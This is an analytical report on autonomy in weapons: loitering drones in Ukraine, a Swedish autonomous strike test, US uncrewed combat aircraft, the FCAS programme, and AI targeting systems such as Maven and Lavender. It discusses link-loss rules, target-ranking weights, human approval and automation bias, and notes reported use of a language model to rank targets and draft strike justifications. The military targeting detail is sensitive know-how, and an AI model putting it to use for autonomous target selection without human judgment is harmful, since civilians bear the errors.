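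CSIS gives more recent figures for Russia. Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and around $5,000 once it had better optics and a satellite link for reconnaissance. Lancet, an older Russian loitering munition with similar capabilities, costs an estimated $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced version of Molniya has basic AI functions, so Russian forces already routinely carry out attacks that can continue without a link.

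### Has a drone chosen its own target in combat?

Claims that a drone has completed an attack without a link to its operator go back at least to Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces retreating from Tripoli in 2020 had come under attack from drones and loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. It documented that the weapon was in Libya and described what it could do, but did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had selected its own target, or anyone killed that way. Many newspapers nevertheless took the report to mean that a robot had hunted down people by itself. STM later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button.

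The evidence is better for V2U, a Russian drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. CSIS concludes that with V2U Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Examples that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of external communication. They carried a powerful Nvidia computer that reportedly ran a neural network trained to recognise objects in images.

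These drones had no modem, so nobody could have steered them or picked a target for them after launch. They may have flown to coordinates that somebody entered beforehand, but their recognition software makes it more likely that they selected targets in flight. According to CSIS, the software recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. An operator who sends such a drone into an area approves a far vaguer description of the target than the operator of a Harpy does.

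CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS interprets this as autonomous selection by a group. But an operator could have redirected the drones if they carried modems for the mobile-phone network, as the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 did. CSIS suggests that V2Us coordinate by recognising markings painted on one another's wings, but says that this is only an inference.

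Footage of a strike rarely shows whether a person or software was steering. Lancet's makers said it had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which might suggest autonomous guidance in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. But a Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, which "takes over and does the job". Both accounts may be true of different attacks.

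The documented practice for Ukraine's own drones is terminal guidance. Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" described the state of the art as "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can still dive into the target its pilot pointed it at after losing the pilot's signal, according to *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, Newser's summary of a New York Times investigation.

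By June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) had reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are "increasingly able to choose their own targets" when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Semafor does not name a specific drone or attack. The claim may well be right, since Ukrainian developers have the necessary components, but it could also be a loose description of terminal guidance, in which the pilot chooses the target and the drone then attacks by itself.

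### The Swedish test

A test in Sweden is a clearer example of a machine choosing its target, because the companies involved wanted people to know about it. In January 2026, at a snow-covered range in Karlskoga, a drone from BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme ("Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition") flew with software from Scaleout Systems. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

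People set the mission's parameters, then pressed a button to start it. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that the drone gave priority to the highest-value target the mission specified, so the parameters included what counted as valuable. The connection to the drone stayed up throughout, and a standby pilot could have taken control but did not intervene. This arrangement is usually called a human on the loop, although neither TechRadar nor Tom's Hardware reports what the pilot could see or what would have been a reason to intervene.

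The software did all its processing on board and did not need the link. But the connection was continuous throughout the test, so the test could not show how the drone behaves when it loses the link halfway through an attack. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout cut the connection to a computer in an Uppsala laboratory rather than to a drone. The computer carried on analysing images at full speed and sent its results when the connection came back.

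Scaleout's fullest description is *From Detection to Autonomous Action*, published in February 2026. Tom's Hardware treats it as an account of a separate flight, and Scaleout does list different target types: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle, but no engineering vehicle. The range was the same, however. Scaleout's article also explains how the company's software gets from a picture to an attack.

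An image-recognition network first finds objects in the video, and gives each a class and a confidence score. The software then works out the distance to each object from how large it looks:

distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres high that appears 30 pixels tall is 100 metres away. The software takes the real height from stored data on each class of vehicle, so if it gets the class wrong, it can also get the position wrong. If it mistakes this vehicle for a type 4 metres high, it will place it 133 metres away. Scaleout reports that averaging over many frames brought position estimates to within one or two metres of the true location.

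The software next ranks everything it has found with a weighted score. The weights can matter as much as what the camera sees. In this invented example the score combines a target's military value with the software's confidence that it has recognised the target correctly:

| | Value | Confidence | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
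| Engineering vehicle | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the drone attacks the engineering vehicle. If the mission planner puts 80 per cent of the weight on value, it attacks the apparent radar vehicle, although its confidence in that identification is only 50 per cent. By setting the weights, the planner has chosen between targets without seeing them. Because a ranking always puts something first, a drone that finds only three tractors could attack whichever looks most like a launcher, unless a separate rule forbids attacks below some level of confidence.

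Scaleout's drone can switch targets in flight if a higher-priority one comes into view. If it loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the attack once it detects the target again with enough confidence. Scaleout says that whether the drone continues the pursuit depends partly on the time and confidence of the last sighting, but it gives no limit for either. It also does not explain how the drone distinguishes the original vehicle from another of the same type that has parked in its place.

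The article mentions neither a standby pilot nor an abort command. It gives no error rate for target recognition and no number of test runs, and does not say whether there were any civilian vehicles on the range. Its figures concern speed and precision, such as the roughly 30 milliseconds the recognition software needed per image, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 60 centimetres. These figures show how well the drone reaches the object it has picked, but not how often it picks the right one, and one successful strike is little evidence of that. BAE's own release about the event omits the strike, as TechRadar noticed.

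Scaleout also offers to update the recognition software on whole swarms of drones without manual intervention, using data that units collect in the field. TecnoAndroid quotes Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, as saying that a model trained in the desert works badly in a city, and that several new versions in one day would be an advantage. He is probably right, but a commander who approved attacks on "radar vehicles" in the morning may be sending out drones that classify different objects as radar vehicles by the afternoon. The legal review of a weapon also relies on tests of a particular version. Sweden has not ordered the ALMA drone, and nobody has used it in combat.

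### What the drone does when the link fails

Every remotely piloted weapon needs a rule for what it does if it loses its link. Somebody has to set that rule before launch, so a commander who approves an attack on a particular truck also authorises the rule, even if nobody mentions it.

| The drone's rule | What happens to the approval | Main military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | It ends | The truck escapes and the drone may be lost |
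| Wait for the link to return | It is on hold | The battery drains while the truck moves on |
| Continue against the approved truck | It stands, but nobody can withdraw it | A mistake becomes irreversible |
| Search for a new target | A category replaces the truck | The drone may hit something nobody would have approved |

If a drone aborts or waits, a person still makes the decision. Some Ukrainian drones do something similar when jamming cuts off their satellite navigation. A developer told IEEE Spectrum that his drone can recognise landmarks such as crossroads and either return home or fly on through the jammed area until the signal comes back. Waiting suits a large drone with hours of fuel better than a small quadcopter with only minutes of battery.

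The military case for letting a drone continue its attack after it loses its link is that a jammer would otherwise protect everything around it. Horowitz calls the ability to finish an attack without a link "an absolute necessity" for militaries that face heavy jamming. On Bondar's figures, a unit without terminal guidance must send several times as many drones for the same result, and its pilots spend longer near the front. Aborting is not always safer for civilians, because a jammed drone may crash with its warhead intact.

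A drone that can search for a new target is useful because missile launchers and radars move, and may be gone by the time it has flown 50 kilometres to find them. It can then look for another. It can also go where no radio link reaches, and if it has no link at all, the enemy has no signal to jam. One operator could launch many of these drones, which matters to an army short of trained pilots.

The objection to both rules is that the scene may change after a human last sees it. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres in 5 to 50 seconds. In 50 seconds, a pedestrian can walk about 70 metres, far enough to reach the truck from a nearby house, or a soldier can get out of the truck and surrender. The legal duty to cancel a mistaken attack helps little, because without a link the pilot cannot see the change or act on it.

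When the target stays put, supporters of terminal guidance can fairly answer that artillery crews have always accepted this risk. A shell may be in the air for a similar time, cannot be recalled, and is less likely than a guided drone to hit what the crew aimed at. But if the target moves, the shell still lands at the place the crew assessed, while the drone follows the target. A truck driving at 10 metres a second covers 500 metres in those 50 seconds, and may go from an empty road into a village street where nobody has weighed the harm to civilians. A rule that the drone must break off the attack if the target leaves a set area would meet much of this objection, provided the drone can still determine its position.

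The objection is much stronger when the drone searches for a new target. At the same speed, it needs about 42 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, and no person has looked at the object it then attacks. Approval to attack the truck does not cover this attack, which would need a second approval that named a class of targets, an area and a time, as a Harpy operator's does. If the drone has a search rule that the officer did not consider, and the enemy switches on a jammer, the drone may attack any truck its software can find, although the officer approved an attack on only one.

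## Uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with fighters

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets that carry air-to-air missiles and fly alongside crewed fighters. It calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and journalists often call them loyal wingmen. They are much larger and more expensive than the attack drones used in Ukraine. The Air Force promises that a person will decide on every shot.

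These aircraft are meant to add missiles and sensors to a formation without risking more pilots. Each will cost about a third as much as a conventional fighter to build and operate, according to an estimate in New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*. The US Air Force chose two designs for production on 16 June 2026, according to the Military Officers Association of America's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the service wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000.

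### Two aircraft and two layers of software

General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury; the Y marks a prototype. According to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026), Vengeance can carry missiles in an internal bay, which helps hide it from radar, while Fury carries them under its wings.

Each aircraft runs two layers of software. The flight software keeps it stable and turns a command, such as a new heading, into movements of the control surfaces. The mission software takes a broader order, such as an order to patrol an area, and works out which headings to fly. The Air Force gets the mission software from separate companies and owns the standard that connects it to the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) names Collins as the supplier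 for the YFQ-42 and Shield AI for the YFQ-44. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, either aircraft should be able to run either company's product.

Because of this split, the Air Force can update the mission software across the fleet without modifying the airframe, which its officials consider a main benefit. But the mission software also interprets the pilot's orders. After an update, the same order could make the drone approach a target differently or request consent at a different moment, so pilots would have to learn the new behaviour before relying on it.

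### The link to the cockpit

Most of the early tests used the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, as a stand-in. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed one from a tablet in the cockpit. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* reports that the orders travelled over tactical data links and software-defined radios made by L3Harris. The Air Force tried a different cockpit interface in February 2026, when an F-22 pilot sent the drone on patrol and ordered simulated attacks on airborne threats. According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force*, a General Atomics vice-president had admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. In May an F-35 controlled an MQ-20 through a low-orbit satellite link.

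An F-22 pilot first directed one of the new aircraft, a YFQ-44A, in October 2026. The pilot gave "high-level directives", and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor the mission software, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026).

New Atlas describes the first F-22 test as on-the-loop control. The term fairly describes how the drone flew, but the pilot released no weapon. A pilot could be on the loop for a drone's flying while remaining in the loop for weapon release, which is roughly what the Air Force says it intends.

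### Who approves the shot

The Air Force stated its rule in July 2026 in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026). Under the rule, CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator, who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times, may decide to release a weapon. In the same news release, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, says the aircraft can carry out the "weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

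Both statements hold if the pilot approves a specific target and the drone then manoeuvres, chooses when to fire and launches the weapon. But "parameters" could also mean an area and a class of target, within which the drone fires at anything that matches. The first reading is more likely, because the press release stresses that earlier tests had checked whether the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely. However, the wording also allows the second reading, and the press release does not set the rules of engagement.

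The phrase "at all times" is accurate only while the link works, and the press release does not say whether consent lapses if the link fails before the drone fires.

### Four missile shots

By early December 2026, both American aircraft had fired an AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that many Western fighters carry. In July, the YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November, the YFQ-42A fired its missile from its internal bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*).

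These tests can show that the missile separates safely and that an operator's command reaches it, which engineers need to know first. They don't show whether an operator would recognise a wrong target, because a digital target leaves nothing in the sky to hit or misidentify. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports that both aircraft were due to take part in Emerald Flag, a test exercise, in December.

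Turkish and Australian uncrewed aircraft had already destroyed real targets. Baykar, the Turkish maker of the jet drone Kizilelma, announced at the end of November 2025 that the aircraft had tracked a jet target drone over the Black Sea with its own radar and shot it down with a Turkish missile. Baykar's crews control their aircraft from ground stations, so consent to fire probably came from the ground over Kizilelma's control link, although the shot itself did not demonstrate this.

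Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing builds there, destroyed its target in a test on 8 December 2025 (TWZ, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar plane with a mission crew at consoles, gave consent to fire. The engagement needed three aircraft, whereas Kizilelma carried both the sensor and the missile.

### One engagement, three aircraft

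Boeing (2025) describes the Australian engagement step by step. The MQ-28, the E-7A and an F/A-18F fighter took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, the E-7A operator took charge of the MQ-28 and oversaw the engagement. The F/A-18F flew in formation with the MQ-28, then identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft received the targeting data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A to attack, and fired its AIM-120.

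Before the MQ-28 fired, someone on the fighter's side of the network had identified the target and someone on the E-7A had approved it. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but in US policy terms the MQ-28 was closer to a semi-autonomous weapon. Boeing does not name the data link that carried the approval. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) gives a shorter account that describes the MQ-28 as the E-7A's loyal wingman and does not mention the fighter.

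The approver in such an engagement can use a screen to check the target's position and speed, whether it has answered an identification query, and where friendly aircraft are. An E-7A operator can also compare the fighter's track of the target with the E-7A's own radar data. The approver cannot examine the raw radar signal that the fighter received, and nobody can see the target with the naked eye at the ranges where an AIM-120 is most useful.

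A fighter pilot who has to approve a weapon release may have less information. Pilots of stealthy aircraft often keep their radars off, because an enemy can detect the transmissions. Such a pilot may depend entirely on a track that another aircraft has sent. The track's age then matters, because a target flying at 300 metres a second moves 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. Software can predict the target's new position, but the prediction will be wrong if the target has turned.

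A shared track can also look like better evidence than it is, as the matching Patriot reports did in 2003. If one sensor misidentifies one aircraft in a hundred, and a second errs independently at the same rate, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in ten thousand cases. But if other screens only repeat the first sensor's track, the chance of error is still one in a hundred. A pilot can guard against this only if the display distinguishes tracks measured by several sensors from tracks copied from one.

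The pilot also has little time. If the drone and its target fly towards each other at 300 metres a second each, the distance between them shrinks from 60 kilometres to 30 in 50 seconds. If the target appears at 60 kilometres and the drone has to fire by 30, that leaves only those 50 seconds to identify the target, check its surroundings and consent. An operator at a console can spend all of that time on one target, but a fighter pilot also has to fly an aircraft, perhaps under fire.

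The Australian test was easy in this respect, because the crews knew beforehand that a target drone would be in the range's airspace. The test showed that three aircraft can pass a track and an approval between them quickly enough to hit a target. It could hardly have shown how often an approver catches a wrong track, because the test included no wrong tracks.

### How many drones can one pilot direct?

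Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data". *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) also reports proposals for three to eight drones per crewed fighter. An earlier plan, reported in New Atlas, paired 1,000 drones with 500 fighters, or two each. All three F-22 tests paired the fighter with a single drone, so they could not show how more drones would affect the pilot.

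*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports a laboratory study of a related job, in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. Their performance and situational awareness fell markedly with 16 missiles. The results suggested that people do much worse once they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

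The study does not show that a pilot can direct 12 drones. The participants sat at a two-screen console with no aircraft to fly, and the missiles operated largely on their own. The 70 per cent threshold is more useful because it also applies, at least roughly, to someone who is already busy.

Suppose a pilot spends 24 seconds of every minute on the fighter and 6 seconds supervising each drone. Suppose too that, in a fight, each drone sends one approval request in the same minute, and the pilot takes ten seconds to answer each one. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

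| Drones | Share of the pilot's time on patrol | Share when every drone asks to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 60% | 93% |
| 3 | 70% | 120% |
| 4 | 80% | 147% |
| 8 | 120% | 253% |

On patrol, this pilot can manage three drones. In a fight, two already take up nearly all the available time, and with three the pilot has to rush, ignore a request or stop watching the fighter. Tests on patrol would therefore overestimate how many drones the pilot can manage in a fight. If better autonomy halved the supervision each drone needs, three drones would take 55 per cent of the pilot's time on patrol but still 105 per cent in a fight, because approvals would take as long as before.

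Cropsey wants the decision to be "largely intuitive" for the person in the fight, and compares a good display to a phone, which is complex inside and simple to use. A confusing display would make pilots slower and more error-prone, but a simplified one can hide how the system reached its answer. That rarely matters to someone using a phone, but a pilot approving a missile shot needs to know when the evidence is thin. It would help to keep the display plain for well-supported tracks and make it look clearly different when a track is old or the sensors disagree.

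A pilot short of time may also give broader approvals. Instead of judging four targets separately, the pilot may approve all four together or tell the drones to engage anything hostile ahead of the formation. Either takes a few seconds, but the second replaces four decisions with a rule. The Air Force could instead send the requests to a crew such as the E-7A's, whose mission operators don't have to fly the aircraft. That would keep the decisions separate, but every shot would depend on a longer link and on a large aircraft that an enemy will try hard to shoot down.

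### FCAS and the requirement for human control

In Europe, a group of engineers, officials and outsiders tried to settle such questions before anybody built the aircraft. France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. The plan combined a new crewed fighter, uncrewed "remote carriers" to fly with it, and a data network called the "combat cloud" to link them to other aircraft and command posts.

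Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up an ethics forum for the programme in 2019. Officials, academics and church representatives discussed with engineers how FCAS could use artificial intelligence and still leave an accountable person in control. The aim was to turn this principle into engineering requirements from the start, for example about what a pilot must see before confirming a target. These requirements are easier to meet while the cockpit is still being designed, because once engineers have fixed the displays and data formats, adding the source and age of every track may mean redesigning both.

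The fighter was cancelled after Dassault, which led its development, and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, could not agree on who controlled the design, how to share the work or who owned the resulting technology. According to Jurnalul's *Un nou rateu al UE*, a Romanian report, France also wanted an aircraft that could fly from carriers and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany needed neither. The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS* dates the end to 6 June 2026, when Chancellor Friedrich Merz told President Emmanuel Macron of his decision to end the project. The news became public two days later. The partners had by then committed about €3.4 billion without building an airworthy demonstrator.

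Within days, Airbus joined seven other German companies and a group of Spanish firms to pursue a new fighter (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*). A German official told Shephard Media (*FCAS future fighter jet collapse*) that the combat cloud network would continue without the joint fighter as a "European system of systems". Jurnalul reports that the two defence ministries would draft a new plan for cooperation.

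The future of the drones is less certain, because without a common fighter the partners don't have to agree on a common drone. The French Dispatch, an opinionated newsletter, says the drones and the cloud will apparently continue under the old name, and dismisses the arrangement as a fig leaf. That may be too harsh on the cloud, since two air forces that expect to fight together have good reason to want a shared network. According to Up in the Sky's *Europese straaljager lijkt uiteen te vallen* (2026), industry proposed in February that separate French and German fighters share one.

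The effect on human control depends on which part of the system each requirement concerned. Rules for a shared cloud could still require every track to identify the sensor that measured it and the time of measurement, and every order to fire to identify the person who approved it. Both countries' aircraft would then receive the evidence in the same form, which would preserve some of the forum's purpose.

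However, a network cannot make a cockpit display that evidence or give the pilot time to read it. Each national project now needs its own requirements for the cockpit. Airbus has some reason to keep the existing ones, because it helped to found the forum. Dassault can start afresh, and France might let pilots approve a class of targets while Germany insists on one target at a time. A German pilot's drone could then receive a target through the cloud that a French pilot had approved under the looser rule, unless the message also recorded exactly what the approval covered.

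Years of delay had also left the programme without a demonstrator, so nobody could put a pilot in the planned cockpit, send a false track through the network and see whether the pilot noticed. The forum could write down what a pilot should be able to check, but the programme ended before anyone could test it in flight.

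## Target lists produced by software: Maven, Lavender and the Iran war

An operator who approves a drone's missile shot judges one aircraft that sensors are already tracking. Much targeting starts earlier, when a decision-support system searches data for possible targets and lists them. Each entry is a target nomination, a proposal to make a person, object or place a target, and someone with authority approves or rejects it. The United States and Israel have both used such systems in war, and in both cases officials with inside knowledge have described weak human checks.

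### From raw data to a nomination

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works.

Maven first merges data, which can include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

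Image-recognition software then searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst confirms or rejects the software's label and can select the object as a target. Another program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the target, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The request for approval goes up the chain of command on the same platform, and the order to strike comes back down on it.

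Maven also includes a large language model, which answers questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. This model has been Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over limits on its use. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from a finished justification has to notice what is missing from it, which is hard when the text reads well.

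Planners also load sites that an intelligence database already lists as military, so not every nomination starts as a yellow box. The two kinds of nomination go wrong in different ways. Air Force Times cites figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. Image recognition has probably improved since then, but a better detector can't correct a database entry that was true ten years ago and is now wrong unless somebody runs it on a recent picture of the site and compares the result with the entry.

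### Who supplied the figures for speed

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000, or about 430 a day.

The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre. Probasco interviewed people who built and used Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and watched one of its exercises. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The comparison rests on exercises in which units fired at practice targets, so it doesn't test how well the smaller team would avoid mistaking a civilian site, such as a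 school, for a military target.

Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped for 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. Tom's Hardware reports second-hand that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency then overseeing much of Maven, said in March 2026 that it could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. Generating a recommendation is much easier than deciding on one. If a cell of 20 people did nothing but decide on 1,000 recommendations an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

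CSIS cites another claim, from an unnamed official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, provides more direct evidence. People involved in an internal Pentagon review said that staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

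The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025, and by September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

All these figures measure speed or scale. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but it doesn't give the rates of wrong nominations before and after Maven that it would need to support this claim. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that targets are legitimate. He also thinks leaders have confused speed with victory. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

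### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used at least two decision-support systems in Gaza. The Gospel, which the Israeli military has publicly acknowledged, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a machine had generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021. The army had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

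The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, which lists people as targets, in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender used surveillance data to score nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Changing phones often could raise a person's score, for example. Commanders chose the score above which someone counted as a militant, so they could lengthen the list by lowering the threshold. At its longest, the list held about 37,000 people.

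The officers said that staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct, after which the army approved the list for wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. That check would not catch a man whom Lavender had confused with somebody else.

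The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. The dispute is partly about words, since a database that combines evidence about a person can also produce a score. The two accounts of how long the checks took could both be true, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Six insiders who broadly agree deserve weight, but the figures of 20 seconds and 10 per cent are recollections by unnamed people, and no outside investigator has published the records that would settle the dispute.

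### How far 20 seconds goes

The Lavender figures allow a rough estimate of what a quick review achieves.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | Assumed, close to the first day's total in Iran |
| Time for each | 20 seconds | Reported by an Israeli officer |
| Share that is wrong | 10% | Reported by Israeli officers |
| Share of the wrong ones that review catches | 30% | Assumed |

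One reviewer needs 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours, to go through the list. The reviewer catches 30 of the 100 wrong targets and approves the other 70. If the reviewer also approves all 900 correct targets, 970 attacks go ahead and about 7 per cent of them are against wrong targets, compared with 10 per cent of the original list.

If half an hour on each target would catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, ten wrong targets would get through instead of 70. The work would take 500 hours, or 63 people for one eight-hour shift. That is more than three times a targeting cell of 20, but only about 3 per cent of the 2,000 staff in Probasco's comparison. An army that automates the search could move a few dozen of the people it saves to review and still need far fewer staff than before. The software therefore does not force commanders to rush the review, and haste at this stage results mostly from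 their decisions about staffing and deadlines.

Extra time helps only if the reviewer checks the nomination against something other than the database it came from.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The 30 per cent is the softest number in the calculation. Experiments on automation bias give some idea of whether it is too low.

In a classic 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. Both groups could see the same instruments, but students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97 per cent.

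Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published an experiment on simulated missile strikes in 2024, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile. A robot or an animated figure on the screen then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants gave a final answer. They didn't know the responses were random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answers 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. About 70 per cent of their first answers were right, compared with about 50 per cent of their final ones.

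These participants were not soldiers and had only a fleeting memory to rely on, so it was reasonable for them to defer to a second opinion. A trained analyst with a recent photograph should stick to their own judgement more often. But a real system is right far more often than a coin toss, so its users have more reason to trust it, as the Patriot crews did. Holbrook's result suggests that reviewers who rely on a glance could easily miss most of the wrong nominations, as the calculation assumes, but it does not establish a rate for any army.

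Trust in AI advice varies with experience of AI, but not linearly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too wary of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave them more likely to over-trust AI than no course at all. Senior officers may be affected too. Schneider, introducing his interview with Horowitz, sees the greater risk in generals who over-trust their dashboards.

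### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the following account relies on officials who spoke anonymously to reporters and on public images.

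The database error was years old. By 2017, walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. According to the Los Angeles Times, a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a separate system. That system was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

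The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Central Command officers drew up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds, citing a later New York Times report, that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, when the playground was already visible from space. Either the pictures were older than that, or they showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school.

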